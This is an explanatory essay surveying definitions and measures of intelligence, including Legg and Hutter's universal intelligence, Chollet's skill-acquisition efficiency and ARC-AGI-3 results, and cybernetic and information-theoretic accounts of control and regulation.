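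Suppose only three environments exist, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. The rewards in this example are invented.

| Environment | Weight | Chess program's reward | General learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the next letter in a repeating pattern | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Using a playground slide | 1/4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 1/8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unweighted average | | 0.33 | 0.30 |
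| Weighted sum | | 0.125 | 0.3375 |

The chess program has a slightly higher unweighted average, but the general learner scores much higher once the weights are applied. Real chess would count for far less. If the shortest program specifying it were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to the score.

Legg and Hutter accordingly rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner. It keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, picks the best action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. A version that remembers two steps ranks higher, and one that also plans two rewards ahead ranks higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.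 Its top rank is not independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI.

### Predicting the world and changing it

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) distinguishes passive problems from active ones. In a passive problem, the agent's guesses don't affect what it observes next. Examples include predicting the movements of the planets and investing in the stock market when the investor is too small to move it. In an active problem, such as chess, the agent's moves can affect what happens later. The coin game is passive because a guess decides who keeps the money but doesn't change how the next coins fall.

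The slide is an active environment in which an agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next cycle for a larger one. The rewards halve with each cycle. Resting through the first two cycles earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/4, or 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom. To do well, an agent has to give up the small reward for resting so that it can earn the larger one for sliding.

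For both kinds of problem, the sum multiplies expected reward by weight, with no bonus for changing the world. In the three-environment example, an agent that guesses letters perfectly and does nothing else scores 0.5, while an agent that is perfect at both the slide and chess scores only 0.375. The guesser scores higher because its game has the shortest program. The full sum could favour either kind of agent, depending on which kinds of environment have short programs.

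In some environments, the agent's actions make no difference. An extremely complicated environment might always give the maximum reward, so that every agent does equally well in it. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) proposes a finite version of the measure, restricted to "reward-sensitive" environments. In these, an agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes environments where actions make no difference, but not guessing games, since a different guess can lead to a different reward.

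Legg and Hutter want tests to include active problems. They criticise the C-Test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". This is a reason to include active problems, but not to give them extra weight. If warmth is the reward, the fox with the thick coat and the person with the stove do equally well on their hillside. The person can do better only in other environments, where a thick coat doesn't help.

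### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. Any such machine can run another's programs through a translator, so changing machines alters each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain that the choice of machine is therefore fairly harmless for prediction, because it changes the number of errors only by a constant. They show that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI, because an agent that never tries an action may never find out what reward it would have received, whereas a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed.

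To demonstrate this, they choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as one that predicts only every third binary digit correctly. They then design a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If AIXI uses this machine, it will keep to the policy unless it expects the policy to bring almost no reward. In the example, it will therefore get only a third of the digits right, fewer than the half it would get by tossing a coin.

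The measure itself is just as easy to rig. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. In the three-environment example, a reference machine that gave chess a weight of 1/2 and the guessing game 1/8 would give the chess program a score of 0.5 and the general learner about 0.19.

Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity. But measuring complexity also requires a standard. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines based on how easily each one simulates the others, which failed because the probabilities never settle into a stable distribution. Another proposal requires a short translator between the chosen machine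 and a trusted one, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the choice to the trusted machine.

Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world*, accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary. They propose learning a machine on which the agent's actual environment and good policies for it both have short programs. This may be a good way to build an agent, but it does not provide a single scale for all environments. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that dependence on the machine might be useful, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, to measure chess intelligence, one could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs.

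That is probably the best reply, but it brings back Toby's question about which domains should count. Legg and Hutter rightly say that the "no free lunch" theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. But the ranking of agents then depends on the weights, which the reference machine determines.

### Unlimited computing and outside rewards

Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, universal intelligence doesn't penalise the use of computing time or memory. Legg and Hutter argue that such a penalty is either superfluous or wrong. If every real machine has limited resources, those limits already lower its score. If somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that if a rat had human-level abilities, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because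 its brain was smaller.

The rat is a persuasive example for defining intelligence as success in many environments, but a giant table of stored answers seems to count against it. Leike and Hutter point out that a table of AIXI's actions for enough early steps would score almost as well as AIXI. Many people would hesitate to call a table intelligent, and François Chollet objects more generally that measures of skill don't account for how a system acquired that skill. Legg and Hutter answer that they care only about how well the system works. Their measure does reward one kind of efficiency, though, because an agent that learns from less experience misses fewer chances to earn rewards.

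The measure also cannot be computed exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, began exploring how to turn the definition into a practical test. The obvious approach is to run an agent in a large sample of environments and replace Kolmogorov complexity with something a computer can calculate. One candidate is Levin complexity, which also takes a program's running time into account. However, this makes slow environments count as more complex and does not penalise slow agents.

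Another objection is that the reward comes from outside the agent, whereas the pain of touching a hot stove comes from inside the person. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues rewards. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience. They don't give the agent control of it, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum reward, much as a person might take drugs.

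This arrangement puts all agents on the same scale, but it counts only their success in pursuing the reward. A strong chess player who is trying to lose will get a low score, even if losing reliably takes great skill. Optimisation power would include that skill, because it ranks outcomes by the player's own preferences.

### Rewards and punishments

Alexander and Hutter allow punishments by letting rewards range from −1 to 1. They pair each environment with a *dual*, in which every reward has the opposite sign. Each agent also has a dual, which acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. They construct a reference machine whose programs all start with the keyword POS or NEG. Changing POS to NEG reverses the rewards without changing the program's length, so an environment and its dual always have equal weight.

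On such a machine, an agent and its dual have opposite scores, such as 0.3 and −0.3. An agent with a negative score tends to collect punishments. Someone who knew the score was negative could still get good work out of the agent by reversing its rewards.

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. This applies to agents that act at random and to agents that always repeat the same action. Suppose pressing the left button earns a reward of 0.4 in an environment with a weight of 1/8. An agent that always presses it gains 0.05 there but loses 0.05 in the dual. An agent that learns could press left in the first environment and look for a better action in the dual. With Legg and Hutter's original rewards, which are never negative, a random agent scores low but not necessarily zero, since some environments give rewards whatever it does. Leike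 and Hutter note that a suitably symmetric weighting on the scale from 0 to 1 would give a random agent a score of 1/2.

Alexander and Hutter also consider ignoring the minus sign. Somebody who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the answers as well as somebody who gets every one right. They treat the two versions as equally valid, because one measures performance and the other measures how consistently an agent can push rewards in either direction. Ignoring the sign would recognise the intelligence of a player who loses on purpose, but not that of an agent whose aims are unrelated to the reward.

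### How the standard cases score

The random walker, treated as an agent that chooses each step by chance, scores 0 on the symmetric version. More surprisingly, so does a chess program like Deep Blue. Its goal is built in and it picks its moves without using any reward, so it would keep winning in an environment that punished wins, and its successes and failures cancel out. Even such a strong player can score 0 because the measure counts finding out what to aim for as part of intelligence. On the original version, the program scores low because chess has very little weight.

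A thermostat also scores 0 on the symmetric version if the reward is the householder's comfort, because it responds only to the temperature. The bacterium's score depends on what the tester counts as the reward. It may score above 0 if the reward is sugar, because it responds to sugar, but it scores 0 if sugar is only an observation and the reward is something it ignores, such as the number of descendants.

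The ball and natural selection have no score because nobody has defined a reward for them. We could give the ball a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom, but it has no actions to choose from, so there would be nothing to measure. For natural selection, we could treat new variants as actions and surviving offspring as the reward, but the formula gives no reason to prefer this choice to any other.

The human engineer should do well in simple environments, where she can spot the pattern and use it. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well she would do in others. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that a person's universal intelligence may not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms. This is awkward for a definition that started from descriptions of human intelligence. Her score would probably be higher on a reference machine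 on which gravity, steel and other people had short programs, but someone would have to choose that machine to suit her.

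## Intelligence as adaptation

Suppose an electrician works out which setting of the hut's three switches gives 21 °C, and fits a timer that selects it every evening. The timer scores three bits a night, the same as a traveller who found the setting by trial and error, but the timer's score is due to the electrician. Then somebody rewires the switches. The timer keeps selecting the old setting, whatever temperature that now gives, while the traveller tries the settings one by one and has the hut at 21 °C again within eight nights.

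The case for defining intelligence as adaptation generalises from examples like this. A system that steers well only because somebody built it for the task shows its builder's intelligence. To learn about the system's own intelligence, we should measure how it copes with something nobody prepared it for. The AI researchers Pei Wang and François Chollet have each developed this idea in detail.

### Too little knowledge and too little time

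In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as adaptation by an information-processing system that has insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is sufficient if the system already has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. Resources are sufficient if the system can carry out that procedure, which mostly means having enough time. Wang breaks insufficiency down into three conditions.

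The system must be *finite*, with roughly constant speed and memory, so it has to ration them. Every real machine is finite, so this requirement mainly excludes theoretical agents like AIXI, which considers every possibility. Legg and Hutter saw no need to count resources, but Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually think it clever to go through all the options and pick the best.

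The system must also work in *real time*. New tasks may arrive while it is busy, and an answer loses value the longer it takes. This requirement excludes programs that take one problem at a time and run until they finish. Wang excludes the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that Herbert Simon helped write, for this reason.

Finally, the system must be *open* to tasks of any content, as long as they come in a form it can take in. Otherwise, a system could cope with its limits by accepting only tasks it can already do. A chess program does this in effect, because its only possible input is a chess position.

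Wang says a system can lack sufficient knowledge and resources when it starts, even if it later solves the problem. The traveller facing the rewired switches, for example, doesn't yet know which setting is warm. The conditions also describe the system's situation as a whole, so an intelligent system may still have some easy tasks.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean adjustment in response to a system's own experience, not evolution. A polar bear's white fur therefore does not count towards its intelligence. Wang calls a fixed ability "instinct" in an animal and "computation" in a computer.

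In his account, intelligence has an advantage over instinct when things change, but slowly enough for the past to be some guide. If nobody touches the wiring, the timer is the better choice, since it needs no cold nights of trial and error. If somebody rewires the switches every afternoon, neither the timer nor the traveller will do well, because what the traveller learned last night no longer applies.

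### Skill that data can buy

Wang defines what kind of system is intelligent but gives no formula for how intelligent it is. Chollet (2019) gives one in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He starts from two ways developers can give a system skill without intelligence. They can build the knowledge in, as the electrician did, or supply so much training data that it covers nearly every situation the system will face.

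Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. He distinguishes the intelligent system from the *skill program* it produces for a task. During training, the system encounters situations, gets feedback and revises the program. The program then responds to new situations with no further help from the system. If a neural network learns a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is a skill program. Chollet regards the network's skill, however great, as only a product of intelligence.

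Chollet's formula uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and H(*S*) its length in bits. H(*S* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *X* as input. He then defines three quantities.

- Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system contains at the start: P = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | initial system)] / H(*S*). Irrelevant knowledge makes almost no difference.
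- Experience, E, is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training. Each step contributes [H(*S* | system) − H(*S* | system and new data)] / H(*S*). Repeating a lesson that the system has absorbed adds nothing, but repeating one that it failed to absorb counts again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing after training on the simplest terms: GD = H(*S* | *T* and initial system) / H(*S*). Here *T* is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

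The full measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that whoever uses the measure places on solving it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to that level, weighted by its probability p(C). A system that only sometimes gets there loses credit.

For example, suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game. The shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long, and both learners start with 200 of those bits, perhaps because they know what suits are. There are three lessons with 100 relevant bits each. One learner absorbs every lesson the first time, so it receives 300 bits. The other absorbs nothing from a lesson until the sixth showing, so it receives 1,800. In both cases the priors and the lessons leave 500 bits for the learner to work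 out. Both end up playing equally well, and so does a third program, whose developer wrote the whole solution in. Setting ω and θ to 1, and assuming that training always succeeds, gives these scores:

| Program | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ready-made player | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would get the same mark on a test of final skill. Extra data can lower the score by adding to E. It can also lower the score by reducing GD, which falls to 0 if the lessons cover every position in the final test, because the simplest program that fits the lessons then already passes.

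Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and must then label −0.1, which turns out to be "true". The simplest rule, "true if above zero", gets this wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than the shortest summary of the past, whereas Legg and Hutter treat trust in simple patterns as the mark of intelligence. But with only two points to go on, −0.1 could just as well have been "false", and the simple rule would then have been right. High generalisation difficulty can therefore mean that a task requires insight, or only that its designer chose an answer the examples didn't predict.

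Chollet's denominator contains only information. He mentions computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but including them would bring back the problem with dividing by resources. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the formula exactly.

He thinks the tasks that count should be ones people choose because they matter to people, and he rejects the single scale of universal intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is general only in the way that an athlete's body is. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, but can't live on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

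Chollet presents this definition as useful for research, not as the only correct one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) seems about right in accepting that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, while doubting that this covers everything people mean by the word.

### Adaptation that acts on the world

William James complained that Spencer's "adjustment" made the mind passive. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget also regarded intelligence as a form of adaptation, but this complaint applies much less to his account. He divided adaptation into two processes. In *assimilation*, a child deals with something new by using a pattern of action it already has, as when a baby who can grasp a rattle grasps a spoon. In *accommodation*, the child changes the pattern because the object doesn't fit it, for example by using two hands to grasp a large ball.

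In both processes the child acts on the object. Piaget's *The Origins of Intelligence in Children* describes his son Laurent, at ten months, dropping one toy after another and varying the position of his arm. Laurent was changing his surroundings and learning from the results. The traveller who tries the switches in turn does much the same. So adaptation can involve plenty of action, and the disagreement with the steering view is over whether to count what the learner gains from acting or what it brings about.

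### Where goals come from

Chollet's formula takes the task and its scoring as given. He assumes that the system aims to produce skilful programs and says he won't try to explain why. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think assumptions like this leave out the most interesting part. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition, but the objection applies to Chollet's too. They argue that setting a goal means setting a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, when a system forms or identifies the problems it will solve.

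Giving the system a "universal goal" that covers everything would not help either, because any action that served one part of the goal would harm another. An agent therefore needs a particular perspective before it can act intelligently. Weinbaum and Veitas use the term *open-ended intelligence* for the gradual process in which agents, their boundaries and their goals take shape. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk, since nothing it says is clear at first.

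They also claim that Legg and Hutter's agent can discover its environment but not change it, and Wang makes a similar complaint. This claim is too strong. A chess player changes the board with every move, and only the rule for how the environment responds stays fixed. Even an opponent who learns can follow a fixed rule, if the rule takes the whole history of play into account.

The objection about goals is better. People do acquire aims that nobody set for them, and a measure that fixes the aims in advance can't capture this. But Weinbaum and Veitas give no way to tell whether one system has more open-ended intelligence than another, and they admit that nobody can talk about the concept clearly. For now, the concept shows a gap in the other definitions but isn't an alternative to them.

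### Testing the idea

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to go with his definition. They assume only a few kinds of knowledge that people may be born with: that the world contains objects, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. The puzzles leave out words, arrows and pictures of cats, because people have to learn those. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". The solver studies some examples and infers the rule, but can't try anything out.

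The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), instead presents unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan. People can solve every game, but two leading AI models at first scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

That changed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for a new OpenAI model. They differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model select notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

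Memory seems to explain much of the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra reached 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Chollet's view, this isn't surprising, because a player that forgets what it tried has to learn it again, and the repeated lesson counts as new experience. But it does mean that the score measures the model and its memory together. TNW also notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

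ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and developed a shorthand for keeping track of them. This is good evidence that it adjusted quickly. However, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that a near-perfect score doesn't prove artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are closed and deterministic, so they don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

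Counting actions measures some of a player's experience inside a game, but not its prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula also includes, as P. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing surely has them. The unfamiliarity of the games limits how much this prior knowledge can help, but it doesn't give us a value for P.

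The games also only partly address Weinbaum and Veitas's objection, because a designer has already chosen the goal that the player has to discover.

### Adjusting without achieving, and the reverse

An investor who revises her trading rules every evening based on the day's prices, in a market where prices follow no pattern, would adjust quickly and earn nothing. Chollet's formula would give her no credit for this task, since it counts only training that leads to sufficient skill. Wang's definition would, because he treats adaptation as an attempt and judges an adjustment by the experience behind it, even if it makes things worse.

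This view has some merit, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. But another investor might change her rules every evening by rolling dice. Wang can exclude her, because she isn't using her experience. It is harder to separate two investors who both use their experience, one well and one badly. The obvious way is to compare how they would do in markets where the past is some guide to the future, but that makes success part of the test again. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would fit better with how people talk about animals and human experts. Wang's own *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines intelligence as a system's ability to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources, so he may be close to agreeing.

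A controller that ran a city's water supply flawlessly for fifty years by a fixed rule would achieve a great deal without adjusting. Wang would call its ability computation, and Chollet would give it 0, like the ready-made card player. Yudkowsky would probably mark it down too, because it is good in only one domain. The two approaches differ on the giant table of stored answers, which would steer superbly in almost any domain without learning anything.

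If the builder gets the credit for the table, the adaptation view is right about whose intelligence the table shows. The view is less convincing for a surgeon who learned her craft long ago and can no longer learn anything new. She acquired her skill herself, but Wang's definition would now class it with instinct, even though most people would still say she operates intelligently. Predicting what will happen to her patient, or to the city's water, also requires knowing how good the system is at its task, whatever the source of its skill.

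### The verdict on the seven cases

The ball and the random walker get nothing, because what happened to them earlier doesn't improve what they do later.

The thermostat responds to the room's temperature, but it responds the same way on the thousandth cold night as on the first. A thermostat that learned when the householder gets up would count as slightly intelligent if intelligence is defined as adaptation.

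To tell whether sugar is increasing, the bacterium must keep some trace of what the concentration was a moment ago. It therefore uses experience, but only very slightly, and it inherits the rule for doing so. Chen's worry that defining intelligence as adaptation would count bacteria as intelligent thus applies much more to loose versions of the definition than to Wang's.

Wang excludes natural selection from intelligence because its variations don't arise from experience. Chollet is less definite. He says that evolution fits many accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people don't call it intelligent because it isn't enough like a human. His formula includes what evolution has encoded in an animal's genes among the animal's priors.

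By this definition, the chess program has no intelligence unless it learns. A training procedure that learns chess from scratch has some, and would have more if it learned other games as quickly.

The human engineer ranks highest, at least over the range of tasks that people care about. Chollet's formula can also account for her teachers by counting the mathematics they taught her as experience, which goes in the denominator. If two engineers with the same priors learn to build equally good bridges of an unfamiliar kind, the one who needed less instruction ranks higher. However, nobody knows how many bits of relevant information an engineering degree contains.

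## Purpose as regulation by feedback

The thermostat did not count as adaptive because it never learns, but it does correct errors, unlike the ball and the random walker. During the Second World War, three researchers proposed that purpose consists of this kind of correction.

### Steering by error

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their ideas about purpose to this work. The 1943 paper classifies behaviour by a series of either-or distinctions.

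They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it. A soaring bird is therefore passive, however skilfully it steers, because the energy stays in the air around it. This distinction has little to do with whether the object acts for the sake of an effect, as the bird may well be doing.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues divide active behaviour into random and purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" by an observer as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A roulette wheel is designed to have no such condition. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move towards a particular final position. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a final condition. Rosenblueth and his colleagues admit that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague.

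They are more precise about *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from a goal controls what the object does next. If the torpedo's target drifts left, the torpedo turns left until the error is gone. A frog striking at a fly also has a goal, but the strike is too quick for any signal from the fly to correct it. Some feedback also involves prediction. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's.

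Feedback helps explain how an action can be directed at a goal even though an effect can't cause the action that produces it. The torpedo steers in response to its present error, which is partly the result of its earlier turns, and not in response to the future collision. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scientists had abandoned the concept of purpose mainly because they took it to require causes that come after their effects.

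Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that responds too strongly to an error will overshoot, correct too far the other way and swing more and more widely. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, make similar swings when they lift a glass of water, and so they spill it.

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), the engineer Roger Conant and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a leading theorist of control, point out a more basic limit, which is that a regulator working from errors can act only after an error has occurred. A cow's brain, for example, makes the body produce more heat if the blood cools. But in a stream of icy air, the cow's blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold air before it affects the blood.

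Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". That is true if the regulator can detect every cause of trouble. A heating system with only an outdoor thermometer could respond to a cold night before the house started to cool, but it wouldn't respond to an open window. An indoor thermostat would respond to both, but only after the house had started to cool.

### The homeostat

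An ordinary thermostat corrects the temperature by a fixed rule. In 1948 Ashby built a machine, the *homeostat*, that could also change its rule. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side. Each magnet's position controlled currents that pushed on the other magnets. If the pushes tended to cancel disturbances, all four magnets settled near the middle.

If the pushes instead amplified disturbances, at least one magnet swung to the edge of its range. A switch in that magnet's unit then moved to another of its 25 settings, whose randomly chosen values determined how strongly, and in which direction, the other magnets pushed on it. The switches kept moving until the magnets settled, and the four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection or tie two magnets together, and the homeostat would usually find a new stable arrangement.

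The homeostat adjusts without foresight. Nothing in it represents which setting will work, and it stops at the first one that does. It also keeps no record of its failures, so whenever an old disturbance returns after the switches have moved, it has to search again or, in Chollet's terms, reacquire the same skill.

Such a search soon becomes impractical in a larger machine. Suppose 20 units each have two settings, only one of which works. If no unit settles until all 20 are right at once, random changes will take about a million tries on average. If each unit can settle separately and keep its setting, working through them one at a time takes about 40 tries. Random adjustment therefore works much better when the parts of a problem can be solved separately.

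*W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes Ashby's view that genes can supply a mechanism that "will inevitably tend to adapt" to whatever environment acts on it. "Inevitably" is too strong, since a homeostat with no stable combination among its 390,625 would never stop switching. Ashby also worked out how large a range of responses a regulator needs.

### Requisite variety

Suppose a hut has a heater that adds 6 °C when it is on. There are four kinds of weather, and the traveller wants the temperature to vary as little as possible.

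| Weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 6 °C | 12 °C |
| Cold | 9 °C | 15 °C |
| Cool | 12 °C | 18 °C |
| Mild | 15 °C | 21 °C |

The traveller does best to turn the heater on in bitter or cold weather and leave it off otherwise. The hut will then always be at 12 or 15 °C. No rule for using this heater can keep the hut at the same temperature in all weather. There are four kinds of weather and only two responses, so at least one response must be used in two or more kinds of weather. These lead to different temperatures, because no temperature appears twice in the same column.

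The same argument works for any table in which no column repeats an entry. With *N* disturbances and *M* responses, at least *N*/*M* outcomes remain. In bits, the remaining variation is at least log₂ *N* − log₂ *M*. Here, 2 bits of disturbance less 1 bit of response leaves 1 bit of variation. Ashby published this result in 1956 as the *law of requisite variety*. To hold the outcome constant, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

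A thermostat can hold a room close to 20 °C, even though its heater is only ever on or off, because it switches many times a night. Ten successive choices between on and off make 1,024 possible patterns, which is enough variety for many kinds of weather.

The minimum also depends on the condition about repeated entries. If the hut has a cellar that stays at 11 °C in all weathers, "go to the cellar" is a column with the same entry four times, and a traveller who always goes there will have no variation in temperature. More generally, if a response can bring at most *k* disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum falls to *N*/(*kM*). Thick walls and thick fur also remove variation without responding to it, so a measure of regulation should count them separately from responses that depend on the weather.

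### What a bit of sensing is worth

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a way to do this. Their measure is *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to remove all uncertainty about a quantity. Four equally likely temperatures have an entropy of 2 bits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, distinguish *open-loop* control, which acts without looking at the state of the system, from *closed-loop* control, which looks first. They prove that

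ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller removes when it can sense the system, and ΔH_open is the most that it could remove without sensing it. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C. ΔH_closed can exceed ΔH_open by at most I(X; C), so each bit of information that the controller gains by sensing lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

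If the four kinds of weather are equally likely, a heater that stays on adds 6 °C to every temperature in the hut and removes no entropy. Tossing a coin to decide whether to turn the heater on raises the entropy to 2.5 bits, because the hut may then be at any of six temperatures. A sensor that distinguishes the two colder kinds of weather from the two milder ones provides 1 bit of information. With it, the controller can limit the hut to 12 and 15 °C, which removes 1 bit of entropy, the maximum.

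A less accurate sensor lets the controller remove less uncertainty. In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, a system has two equally likely states, and the controller can either leave the state alone or reverse it. With a sensor that is always right, the controller can remove the whole bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it supplies only about half a bit of information, so the controller can remove only about half a bit of uncertainty.

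The proof treats a controller that has taken a reading as a blind controller facing a smaller range of possibilities. The reading reduces the uncertainty by I(X; C) on average. An action may remove more uncertainty from the smaller range than from the original one, so *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines ΔH_open as the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve from any starting probabilities, not only the actual ones. The action that follows the reading can therefore remove at most ΔH_open more.

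An example shows why they need this condition. A marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups. One lever moves a marble in cup 1 or 2 to cup 1 and leaves it alone in cup 3 or 4. A second lever moves a marble from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, and from cup 2 to cup 4. Pulling either lever without knowing where the marble is removes only half a bit of uncertainty. Somebody who knows whether the marble is in the first two cups or the last two can always get it into cup 1, which removes 2 bits, so one bit of sensing seems to add 1.5 bits. But if the marble had been equally likely to start in cup 1 or 2, the first lever alone would have removed 1 bit, and adding the 1 bit from sensing to that gives the full 2 bits.

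Sensing can be essential just to keep uncertainty about a system from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the control of a *chaotic* system, in which small differences grow rapidly. In one case, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, so a controller needs at least 0.59 bits of information per step to keep the uncertainty constant. In tests of about 10,000 trajectories each, a standard control method came close to the theoretical limit when the sensor reported only which small interval the system was in, and did noticeably worse when the sensor added random noise.

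The bound applies to one reading followed by one action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results on physical entropy for repeated feedback. For a single action, at least, the bound quantifies the difference between a well-insulated hut and a well-informed traveller. The hut's walls contribute to ΔH_open, and any reduction beyond the best blind one has to come from information about the night.

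### Bits of observation and bits of optimisation

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has asked a similar question: how many bits of optimisation can one bit of observation unlock? The example of a safe with a 20-digit binary code shows that the answer can be far more than one, although Touchette and Lloyd's result suggests that it might be one.

If the default is to enter random digits, opening the safe is worth 20 bits and failing is worth 0. Suppose a traveller has narrowed the code to two equally likely possibilities and has one attempt. Guessing opens the safe half the time, for an average of 10 bits. If a single observation reveals which code is right, the traveller scores 20 bits every time. That one bit of observation adds 10 bits of optimisation, and with a 200-digit code it would add 100.

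The ratio of the informed agent's average score to the best blind agent's is still limited. A blind agent can always guess what it would have seen and act on the guess. If the observation has two possible values, the better of the two guesses achieves at least half the informed agent's average score, since no outcome scores below zero. One bit of observation can therefore at most double the average score, and *k* bits can multiply it by at most 2ᵏ.

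The two measures give different values because entropy depends only on how the probability is spread over the outcomes, whereas optimisation power also depends on how rare the good outcomes would have been by default. Before the observation, the traveller has a 50% chance of opening the safe, so the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards the result is certain, so the entropy falls to 0. This fall is 1 bit however long the code is.

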